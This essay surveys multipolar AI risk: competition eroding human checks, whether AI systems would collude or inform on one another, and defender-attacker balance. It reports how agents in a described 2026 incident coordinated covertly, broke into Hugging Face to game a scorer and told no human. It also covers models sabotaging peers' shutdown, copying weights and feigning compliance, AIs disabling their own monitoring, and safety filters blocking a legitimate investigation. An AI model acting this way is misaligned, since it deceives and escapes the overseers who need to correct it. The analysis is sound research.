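Some scenarios don't need AI systems to plan a takeover or even to break a rule. Competition does the damage in five steps:

1. AI learns to do a job that involves decisions, such as approving loans or planning deliveries, more quickly and cheaply than people can.
2. One company keeps a person to check each decision. Its competitor removes the check and lowers its prices.
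3. Customers and investors move to the competitor. The first company removes its own check or shrinks.
4. AI systems now deal mostly with other AI systems, too quickly and in ways too complicated for people to follow. Bringing back the human check would cost far more than keeping it would have done.
5. Governments see the same thing happening between countries. They hesitate to impose the check by law because their economies and armies would fall behind.

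In this kind of scenario, people respond sensibly at each step to what everyone else is doing, yet their choices can lead to a result that nobody wanted. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he expected economic and military competition to continue after advanced AI arrived, with AI systems doing more and more of the competing.

How quickly this happens depends on how much human control slows a company or country down. Suppose two economies start at the same size. The cautious one has people approve important decisions and grows by 10% a year. The other leaves those decisions to AI and grows faster. The table shows the cautious economy's share of their combined output.

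| Growth without human approval | Cautious share after 10 years | Cautious share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% a year | 48% | 43% |
| 15% a year | 39% | 21% |
| 50% a year | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

With a gap of one percentage point, the cautious economy remains a major power for decades, and its people might well think caution is worth the slower growth. With a gap of 40 points, the cautious economy hardly matters after ten years. These growth rates are invented, and the scenarios depend on which row is closest to the truth. An economy with a small share of output can still govern itself, as Switzerland does with under 1% of the world's output. The cautious economy loses control only if its neighbours use their strength against it, buy up what it needs or damage an environment they all share.

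Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI is good at pursuing goals people can measure, but that many of the things people care about are hard to measure. For example, a company can use AI to raise its customers' stated satisfaction more easily than to make their lives better. At first people notice the difference and correct it. As AI systems take over more of the reasoning, the measurements keep improving, but it becomes hard to tell whether anything else does. Christiano expects that some states would slow their adoption of AI and rapidly fall behind in wealth and military strength. Because looking prosperous is itself an easily measured goal, the states that carried on would appear to have chosen well.

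The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a more violent scenario. Training might produce many patterns of behaviour, including some that gain influence, and those would tend to spread because they help an AI system perform well in tests. People would remove the ones they detected, leaving the ones that were hard to detect. A war or a natural disaster would then cause many automated systems to fail at once, and people would be unable to regain control. Rival developers give no protection here if they all depend on systems with the same weakness, which is correlated failure on a much larger scale.

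*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies. It begins when a firm sells software that can do a manager's job. Its customers replace their managers and later their executives, and shareholders are happy because profits rise. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. For a while people get cheap goods and high returns, so regulators, who can't understand the companies, also have little reason to shut them down. By the time most people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies are too well defended to stop. Their factories gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

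Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning it reaches the same result whichever agents take part. If a conscientious board withdraws its company from the production web, another company takes over its customers. Critch concludes that making each AI system obedient to its own company would not solve the problem. Even if every AI did exactly what its company's shareholders asked, the companies could together ruin the planet for everyone, including those shareholders.

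*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need people's cooperation. This gives ordinary people influence even when those in charge don't care about them. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies could do without most people. The paper compares such an economy to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often treat them worse.

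They also argue that trouble would spread between institutions, so that each would be failing when people needed it to repair another. People who lose economic power normally turn to politics, and voters can tax and regulate the companies that have hurt them. But companies with AI would have more money for lobbying, and AI systems would write much of what voters read. A government that relied on AI for its revenue and security would also have less reason to listen to voters.

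An obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that if AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners remain in charge. A few billionaires or officials with obedient AI systems might be a disaster for everyone else, but this wouldn't be an AI takeover, because humans would still be making the decisions. For AI to take over, competition would have to push out the owners as well. This could happen if owners who insisted on approving their company's strategy lost out to owners who let the AI set it. That seems plausible for pricing and logistics. It is less obvious for the company's basic aims, since an owner can set those once and then leave the AI alone, which would barely slow the company down.

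### When competitors accept the same limits

Rivals cause the trouble in all these gradual scenarios, so the objection that they assume no rivals doesn't apply. The scenarios do depend on a different kind of barrier failing, because they assume that laws and treaties won't stop the race. Kulveit and his colleagues argue for this assumption at length. Critch supports it through a story in which regulators can't follow what companies are doing and the public is getting richer. Christiano wrote only a few sentences about it in 2019.

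The premise is open to challenge, because people do restrain competition with rules that apply to everyone. Airlines compete hard on cost, and an airline that could fly with one pilot instead of two would save money on every flight. Large passenger jets still carry two pilots because regulators require it of every airline, so no airline falls behind by complying. A rule requiring every company to keep the human check would prevent the second of the five steps, in which a competitor removes that check and cuts its prices.

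Aviation is an easier case than AI in some ways. Anyone can count the pilots in a cockpit, whereas a company could keep a person who approved every AI decision without reading it. Airlines also gain little by cheating, while a country that secretly let AI run its weapons research might gain a great deal, and other countries would find this hard to detect. The comparison still shows that competition alone doesn't make the loss of human control inevitable. Removing human control must also bring a large advantage, and others must be unable to detect or punish it.

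The pressure to remove human checks also depends on how close the rivals are. Mowshowitz thinks people in the United States worry far too much about other countries catching up, and that this would be true even if the leading American companies paused for a substantial period. He agrees that theft could change this. If he is right, those companies could keep people in charge for some time without losing their lead, but they might still race if they believed their rivals were close. The committee in *AI 2027* had good information about DeepCent, but a real committee might not have good information about its rivals.

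### Whether competition corrects mistakes

Mowshowitz thinks AI would be dangerous whether one system won or many competed. If one AI system took over its company and kept gaining power, no rival would remain to stop it. If there were many systems and none seized power, people would still hand over their decisions to AI one at a time, because anyone who refused would lose out to someone who didn't. In a 2025 post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he called this the baseline outcome even if developers managed to make AI systems obey their users.

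Competition and a single winner are both dangerous, but not necessarily equally so, because competition makes it easier to correct mistakes. When a bank's lending software makes bad loans, the bank loses money and its customers can switch to another bank. If the whole world depended on one system with slightly wrong goals, people would have no alternative to switch to.

The earlier example of the two economies can include this. Suppose that companies without human approval grow by 15% a year but have some chance of collapsing each year because of a mistake that a person would have caught. Cautious companies grow by 10% and never collapse in this way. On average the two groups grow equally fast if

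1.15 × (1 − p) = 1.10,

where p is the yearly chance of collapse. This gives p ≈ 4.3%. If the real risk is higher, the cautious companies gain ground as a group, and competition favours human control. Companies might then keep people in charge without any law, much as they pay for accountants and fire alarms.

Competition corrects a company's mistakes only if that company bears the damage. A company whose AI makes bad loans loses money on them, but a company whose AI helps to use up the world's drinking water shares the damage with everyone and keeps the profit. Customers and more cautious companies also have to survive the mistake for customers to switch to a safer supplier. Competition is therefore good at correcting small, frequent errors and least helpful with the rare, very large ones that writers on AI takeover have in mind.

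It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. In *What failure looks like*, the companies with the best-looking figures win, and AI systems have become very good at improving the figures. Customers who switch from a misleading AI system to a more flattering one end up worse off, even though they are using competition as intended. Switching also doesn't help if every developer uses the same training methods and every system has the same flaw.

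Patel also expects people to depend on superintelligences to understand events and to manage their votes and savings. He worries that documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, aren't making these systems real advocates for their users. If every person had a capable AI that was truly on their side, competition between AI systems would be much more like competition between good lawyers, whose clients stay in charge. But that might still not be enough, as Critch's companies show. Each client's AI could represent its client perfectly and still advise against being the first to slow down, so the clients would need their AIs to negotiate rules that bound all of them.

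## Whether AI systems would check one another or act together

In most of the scenarios above that involve many AI systems, the systems either cooperate against people or keep quiet about one another's plans. But misaligned systems could also obstruct one another, because their goals would differ and each might gain by exposing a competitor.

### The case for mutual checks

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that one AI system could take over the world while others have comparable power. He suggests looking at how power is divided today, such as wealth among individuals, revenue among companies, and influence among states. In each case a few have far more than the rest, but one party rarely holds as much as 80% of the total. Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

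Barnett's estimate depends on what he compares AI systems to. People, companies and states mostly compete with others of roughly their own ability. Among species, however, humans have nearly all the power over what happens on Earth, even though they fight among themselves constantly. Barnett's examples are a good reason to doubt that one AI system would dominate all the others, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI systems as a group would dominate humans.

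*AGI Battle Royale*, an essay by the blogger titotal, explains how rivalry among misaligned systems might protect people. For the sake of argument, titotal grants that each system pursues only its own goal. A system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips is then a mortal threat to one whose goal is to fill it with pencils. Even an updated version of the same system is a threat if its goal has changed slightly. So a misaligned system can't hide and grow stronger for decades, because more competitors that would destroy it appear every year.

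In titotal's model, a system's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and grows by a factor of a each year. The number of competing systems grows by a factor of b, and all of them are equally likely to win the war that follows. If the system attacks after t years, its chance of ending up in control is

0.01 × (a/b)ᵗ

until its victory over humanity becomes certain. Suppose that its strength doubles each year and the number of systems grows by half. It should wait about six and a half years, by which time its chance has risen from 1% to about 7%. Now swap the two growth rates. Its chance falls from the first day, so it should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. In such a world people would see one doomed attack after another, and would have plenty of warning before a stronger system was ready.

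The protection could fail in both cases. In the first, the AI systems wait until they can defeat humanity, do so, and only then fight one another. In the second, a hundred independent attacks with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. titotal accepts that an attacker might get lucky, but expects people to improve their defences after each failed attack, which would make later attempts harder.

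The systems could also form an alliance and share what they know until they were strong enough to win. titotal considers this the worst outcome for humanity but expects such alliances to collapse, and gives an example with two systems:

| | Second system waits | Second system strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First system waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| First system strikes | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

The first number in each cell is what the first system gets. Whatever the second system does, the first gets more by striking (51 instead of 50, or 20 instead of 10). The same is true for the second, so both strike and both do badly. This is the prisoner's dilemma. But a system gains only one point by striking a partner that waits. If the two could agree on a two-point penalty for whoever struck first, neither would want to strike a partner that it expected to wait. Some of titotal's readers pointed out that two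 systems could also agree to pursue a mixture of their goals. titotal replies that only another AI system could enforce such agreements, and that it would have its own reasons to destroy both parties.

The essay's most useful point is that a misaligned system can win people's trust by informing on a competitor, which also removes the competitor. If one system came close to victory, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rivals would help humanity only if one of them cared about humans, but an informer needs only to care about itself. It would keep helping only as long as informing served its interests better than joining the takeover.

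### Five arguments for collusion

The best-known argument for collusion is that AI systems will coordinate far better than people do, perhaps well enough to merge into a single agent. Barnett replies that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Today's systems can't merge, and he expects people to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans. If that ability improves gradually, power will also concentrate gradually, and people can notice and pull back. He would leave the problem of flawless coordination to our smarter descendants.

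But conspirators don't need flawless coordination. Army officers have carried out many successful coups with only telephones and personal loyalty to coordinate them. And gradual change helps only if people understand what they are seeing and are willing to act on it, and the committee in *AI 2027* was not willing to act.

Another argument for expecting AIs to act together is that a developer may run a million copies of one model. Barnett answers that several companies train models separately, and that each company adapts its models to different jobs. He also hasn't yet seen a strong argument that even identical copies would unite. Each copy might care about itself in particular, as identical twins do, and if each wants its own task to succeed, the copies have different goals.

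He is right that shared weights don't guarantee shared goals. But copies can be poor monitors of one another even if their goals differ. If training has left one copy willing to hide things from its supervisors, it has probably left the others willing too, so a developer who uses them to watch one another is relying on monitors with the same flaw they are meant to catch. Copies are also unusually good at predicting each other, because each can judge whether the others would keep a secret from what it would do itself.

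Separately trained models might still resemble one another, because developers use much the same text and methods. They might also share grievances, such as the prospect of retraining or shutdown. Barnett thinks this could be a significant but manageable problem, and suggests giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. Similar goals also don't always give systems a reason to cooperate. Systems that each want a high score gain nothing from one another's scores, while systems that all want people to stop interfering have a common interest, at least until people stop. Similar training is therefore more likely to produce a temporary alliance against an obstacle than a lasting partnership.

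Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could trust one another's promises because they could verify them. Barnett objects to a related idea, that AI systems will cooperate because they use a better theory of decision-making. He thinks cooperation is hard mostly for practical reasons, since it requires communicating and combining efforts without waste, and that very large organisations become inefficient for the same reasons. His objection is a good one when applied to running an empire together, but a secret bargain may require little more than confidence that the other side will keep quiet.

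A stronger objection is that even a model's developers can't easily tell from its weights what it will do. A suspicious system would also need to confirm that the weights it was shown were the ones actually running. If AI systems solve these problems, people may benefit, because the same tools could expose a hidden plan before a system is deployed. But they would probably need a trustworthy AI system to operate those tools.

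Carl Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that AI systems that all want a takeover can act at the same time, leaving none to interrupt the others. His argument doesn't require the systems to have special abilities. He expects the decisive step to come early and to involve only software. The programs that monitor and retrain AI systems run on computers, and a system that hacked those computers could switch off its own supervision. People might keep receiving reassuring reports while the systems prepared to seize weapons and institutions.

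Whether a system joins such a revolt depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose it values a place in a successful revolt at 100, a place in a failed one at −50, and staying out at 10. If the revolt succeeds with probability p, joining is better when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 10,

which means p > 0.4. If people offer a reward that makes informing worth 40, the threshold rises to 0.6. A system that expects the others to join therefore has a reason to join, and one that expects them to inform has a reason to inform first. Barnett's main reply is that AI systems would do better by trading than by fighting, which is a question about the cost of war. But Shulman's argument also starts from the supposition that every system wants a takeover. If some don't, the plotters have to work out which ones without giving themselves away.

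### Making collusion difficult

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely get answers from highly capable AI systems they don't trust by preventing the systems from colluding. Developers would use models with different designs, training and knowledge. They would restrict communication between the models, give them no memory of earlier dealings, and have some of them look for faults in what others propose. A system that tried to cheat would then have to rely on an unfamiliar system to cover for it, without being able to communicate with that system.

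Numbers should help as well, since one informer can ruin a conspiracy. Suppose that 1,000 systems know of a plot and that each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that they all keep quiet is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

If the systems are copies of one model, they may all be disposed to report a plot or all be disposed to keep quiet. Then a 1% chance that the model would report means the plot stays secret 99% of the time, whether there are ten copies or ten million. Drexler's proposal therefore depends much more on how varied the systems are than on how many there are.

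Developers can also test an AI reviewer they don't trust. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a model review code written by a copy of itself, and mixed in some code with flaws that people had planted. A reviewer that lets the planted flaws through is caught, so it can cover for its copy only if it can tell real sabotage from planted flaws.

These precautions have drawbacks for companies, which want their agents to communicate, remember and work together because that makes them useful. A company also prefers to use its own best model for everything, including monitoring, instead of paying a competitor for a different one. And the systems have to stay separate in practice as well as by design.

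### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's report.

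OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally gave many of them tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

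On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in shared software where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that, of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in.

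The agents wanted to pass their test. They had found a way to work out the required answers within hours, but they believed that the scoring program would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped that Hugging Face's files would show them how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason, and 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and received full marks.

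The agents swapped tips, and some became coordinators and assigned work to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would produce information for the rest. One agent with a lot of computing time left was reluctant to end its run to do this, but others persuaded it.

Agents in the group also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages. They occasionally restrained one another. One agent proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

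None of the agents told a human what the others were doing. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to reach anyone, and others raised the matter on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority.

People noticed late, despite earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face discovered the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without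 knowing who was responsible.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the eleven most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, ending the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July, when the company's monitoring flagged unusual activity and staff began to stop the tests. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers.

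### Copies and rivals

All of these agents ran on OpenAI models. METR estimates that about 95% used a single internal model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore strong evidence about how copies of a model and closely related models behave, but weak evidence about how models from competing developers would.

METR's findings count against Barnett's suggestion that copies of an AI might each look after itself. METR noticed no agents that used the others' discoveries while working only on their own task. The agents also immediately understood very terse messages from others they didn't know, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar problems. However, many of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose.

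It also shows what can go wrong with Drexler's plan. The developer intended the separation Drexler recommends but failed to maintain it, and the agents had little of the variety he also recommends. None of the 1,200 participants informed on the others, which looks much more like the result calculated for identical copies than for independent systems.

Competing developers' systems would have had different incentives and training. In the test, one agent's success did not harm the others, and nobody had offered a reward for exposing cheats. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training its agents to work together on shared tasks. A competitor's agents wouldn't have had that particular training, and the competitor could have told them to report intruders. But OpenAI's agents often accepted goals from one another with little suspicion. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging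 Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. If other companies' agents accept goals as readily, a group like this could recruit them even without a shared interest.

AI systems worked against OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted through its security alerts and helped reveal the break-in. Staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from a Chinese developer, on their own computers. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days.

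In the one large case on record, one developer's AI, GLM-5.2, helped people understand and repair the damage from an attack by another developer's AI, as those who expect mutual checks would predict. But this was an easy test of its loyalty, because it read a log after the attack, the attackers had no chance to offer it anything, and it had nothing to gain from their success.

METR's own investigation also used AI to check AI, with less reassuring results. The transcripts were so long that the researchers needed AI agents to read most of them, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted harmful code with an innocent description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the reviewer was lying on purpose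 but couldn't rule it out. Poor judgement is enough to explain the mistake, but it still makes a reviewer unreliable.

### Experiments on how models treat one another

Researchers have begun to test whether a model will protect another model from people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues put seven models from American and Chinese developers into invented workplace scenarios. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI agent, then gave it a task that could affect whether that agent would be shut down. Although nobody asked them to protect the agent, models introduced deliberate errors, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the agent's weights to safety.

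How often models interfered with another agent's shutdown depended on their relationship with that agent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered 15% of the time when the agent had been uncooperative and almost always when it had been cooperative. The presence of another agent also affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro rarely disabled its own shutdown mechanism when alone, but did so 31% of the time on average when another agent was present. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the other agent's shutdown unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it.

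These results are a problem for plans to have one model report another, since a model may protect a peer it is on good terms with. They are weaker evidence for a takeover alliance. The models were protecting a colleague they had been told about, in a short invented story where loyalty may have seemed the natural next step, and they weren't seeking power together. The difference between 15% and nearly always suggests that a model with no history, or a bad one, would get much less protection. That supports Drexler's advice to keep AI systems unfamiliar with one another.

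In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. A misaligned system might therefore pass its goals to models that share its base model, in a form that people can't see, but passing them to a competitor's system would be much harder.

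Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would have matched only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Similar mistakes don't show that competitors' systems would have the same goals, but they do mean that a reviewer from another company will miss more than it would if its mistakes were independent.

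Models can also collude for profit. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs ran a simulation in which AI agents operated competing vending machines, each trying to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself. Like the systems in titotal's essay, it both cooperated and cheated, depending on which paid better. Every member of the cartel made money from the higher prices and none stood to gain by reporting it, so the simulation doesn't show whether a reward for informers would have broken up the cartel.

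## Whether defenders with comparable AI could win

Capable AI systems that refuse to join a takeover and help people resist it may still lose, because the attacker may be stronger and chooses when to strike. An article in Persuasion opposing a ban on superintelligence is more confident, because the same AI that could design deadly viruses could also quickly develop vaccines against them. Vaccines would help, but defenders would also need to have them ready and get them to billions of people in time. Vitalik Buterin makes the defenders' case in more detail.

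### What Buterin thinks defenders could stop

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects to the ending in which superintelligence kills almost everyone. He also expects superintelligence later than 2027, but sets that question aside. In that ending, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

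The AI in the scenario kills people with biological weapons, so Buterin starts there. Engineers are already working on cleaner indoor air, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, tests that quickly tell people they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3 and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together that makes

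4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out when that number stays below 1. Dividing it by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, which leaves little margin. Buterin's overall estimate is a factor of 10 to 20, and measles would still spread at 10. The factors also multiply only if nearly everyone has the equipment and follows the advice.

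Buterin is more optimistic about software than most security experts. If only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find plenty of flaws, but if everyone had one, software companies would run it before each release and fix what it found. He expects flaws to remain where people can't specify exactly what a program should do, and in software that doesn't affect anyone's safety, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be far less powerful than Kokotajlo and his colleagues suppose.

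Buterin wants people to protect themselves from manipulation by getting their information from many separate sources and running a loyal AI on their own devices. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Giving everyone one would take a long time, so he thinks it is more realistic to start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

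He names three conditions for this to work: the leading AI must not control every police force and army, be able to hack all the defences at once, or control what people hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Even under these conditions, he doesn't claim that humans would win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking at all.

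Buterin therefore worries about plans to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned, because defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, the plan would have left nobody able to resist it.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a passage-by-passage reply to the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons. But he doubts that such a company would exist, because he imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying, merging with or crushing their competitors. Almost all of the scenario's inventions would then come from AI systems with the wrong goals.

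Kokotajlo acknowledges that the published scenario doesn't really describe this consolidation in the ending where humanity dies. Buterin had found a real gap, because the story left out capable defenders and Kokotajlo explained their absence only in reply to criticism. With his explanation added, the ending depends on whether a company with a trustworthy AI could stay independent through 2028, rather than on whether air filters work.

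Kokotajlo also thinks that friendly AI systems six months behind the attacker would probably lose, because the attacker might think of a strategy they hadn't considered or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set a company back more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so being six months behind seems fine. They could both be right, depending on whether the attacker needs only software or has to build factories first.

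Buterin's personal advisers have the same problem. In the ending where humanity dies, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough to see through OpenBrain's, but it is also misaligned, and American officials would have good reason not to trust it.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, commented on Kokotajlo's post that all the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AI, and the best AI systems are allied against humanity. If an invention would stop the takeover, he argued, those systems could fail to produce it or produce a bad version.

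Davidson thinks people might catch AIs holding back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that such omissions are easy to excuse. OpenAI doesn't pursue every reform that would limit its own power, but people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about which reforms it should pursue. An AI could similarly run impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a company has much more influence over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI and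 wanted defences would be in a different position. But he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and worry about China instead.

Davidson's comparison would catch only omissions that human experts can recognise. That might be enough for simple defences. People can test an air filter without trusting the AI that designed it. They would have much more trouble checking a vaccine with rare, delayed effects, or a security program with millions of lines of code. So the sabotage objection is weak against Buterin's simplest proposals and much stronger against the advanced ones, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments.

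### Offence and defence in different domains

Whether the defenders could win depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. The balance varies with the method of attack, so other AI systems would help defenders more against some methods than others.

| Domain | What helps defenders | What helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Software | They can look for flaws before release, and one repair protects everyone who installs it | One missed flaw may be enough, and many people install repairs late |
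| Disease | Clean air and early detection work against many diseases | Defenders have to equip whole populations in advance |
| Persuasion | Advisers can check claims, and people can compare sources | Winning over a few decision-makers may be enough |
| Physical force | Many separate armies and police forces are hard to capture together | A larger economy can build more robots and drones |

Software security offers the best current evidence for Buterin's view. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture from late 2026, describes a wave of security disclosures that some people were calling "Black October". Frontier AI systems had found serious flaws in core parts of the internet, and the disclosures were part of an urgent effort to improve software security before attackers could exploit the flaws. The defenders had the strongest tools first, as Buterin's argument requires. They would lose that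 advantage if the system that found the flaws were itself the attacker. The speaker also expects AI to gain another dangerous capability soon and more after that, with each requiring its own emergency effort and the efforts overlapping.

Defenders can also fail to build something well within their ability. Before reading Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example applies well to harms that fall on people who can't pay for protection, but less well to software, since banks and cloud companies already spend heavily on security.

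Kokotajlo worries most about physical force. He argues that France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones from the American and Chinese economies. Finnveden suggested that a government could use AI from different companies in different military units, so that no single system controlled the whole army. But he also thought that all of those systems might be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo expects a government racing China to reject anything that slowed it down.

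An attacker who can choose the domain benefits from the weakest defence. Suppose defenders would stop 95% of attacks through software, 90% through disease, 85% through persuasion and 50% through force. An attacker who picked a domain at random would succeed 20% of the time, but one who knew the figures would use force and succeed 50% of the time. Raising the software figure to 99.9% would make no difference to that attacker. The same applies within a domain, since software consists of thousands of products and an attacker can look for the least secure.

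But a takeover might require success in several domains. If the attacker had to persuade officials to give it an army and then win a war, and the two chances were independent, it would succeed only

0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%

of the time. Improving either defence would now help. Defenders are therefore in much more trouble if the four domains are alternative routes to power than if they are steps on the same route.

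This also explains why Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how to protect people. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves, because hunting requires a powerful authority that watches everyone, which a hostile AI could take over. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it works, but argues that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, since nobody could give everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy because protecting everyone against them isn't feasible.

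### What an attacker would have to do

The practical difficulty of an attack might protect people even if their defences were poor. James Fodor argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra had given this difficulty too little attention. He wrote that putting more intelligence into science doesn't reliably speed it up. Researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, but progress hasn't obviously accelerated. In many fields they have to wait for data or experiments. An AI can master the board game Go in a day by playing against itself, but it can't learn how a new drug affects the body that way.

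New weapons also take years to develop and build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Even with a brilliant design, an AI would need factories, raw materials and repeated tests, and would have trouble hiding them. Fodor also doubts that an AI could inspire loyalty as Napoleon did. A human front man could turn against it, and governments could freeze the money it used for bribes.

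One reader replied that intelligence can replace much experimentation, because a brilliant researcher starts with better hypotheses and designs experiments that rule out more of them. He compared this to speedrunning, where experts finish a video game much faster than good players do, even without exploiting bugs. He also pointed out that advisers have often held real power through the rulers they served. He expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, so defenders might have years to respond or almost no time.

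Fodor's examples are also fairly slow, because peacetime weapons programmes have little reason to hurry. In 1940 an American company built the first P-51 Mustang airframe in under four months. But the company already had factories and experienced engineers, which supports Fodor's point that an attacker needs more than a good idea.

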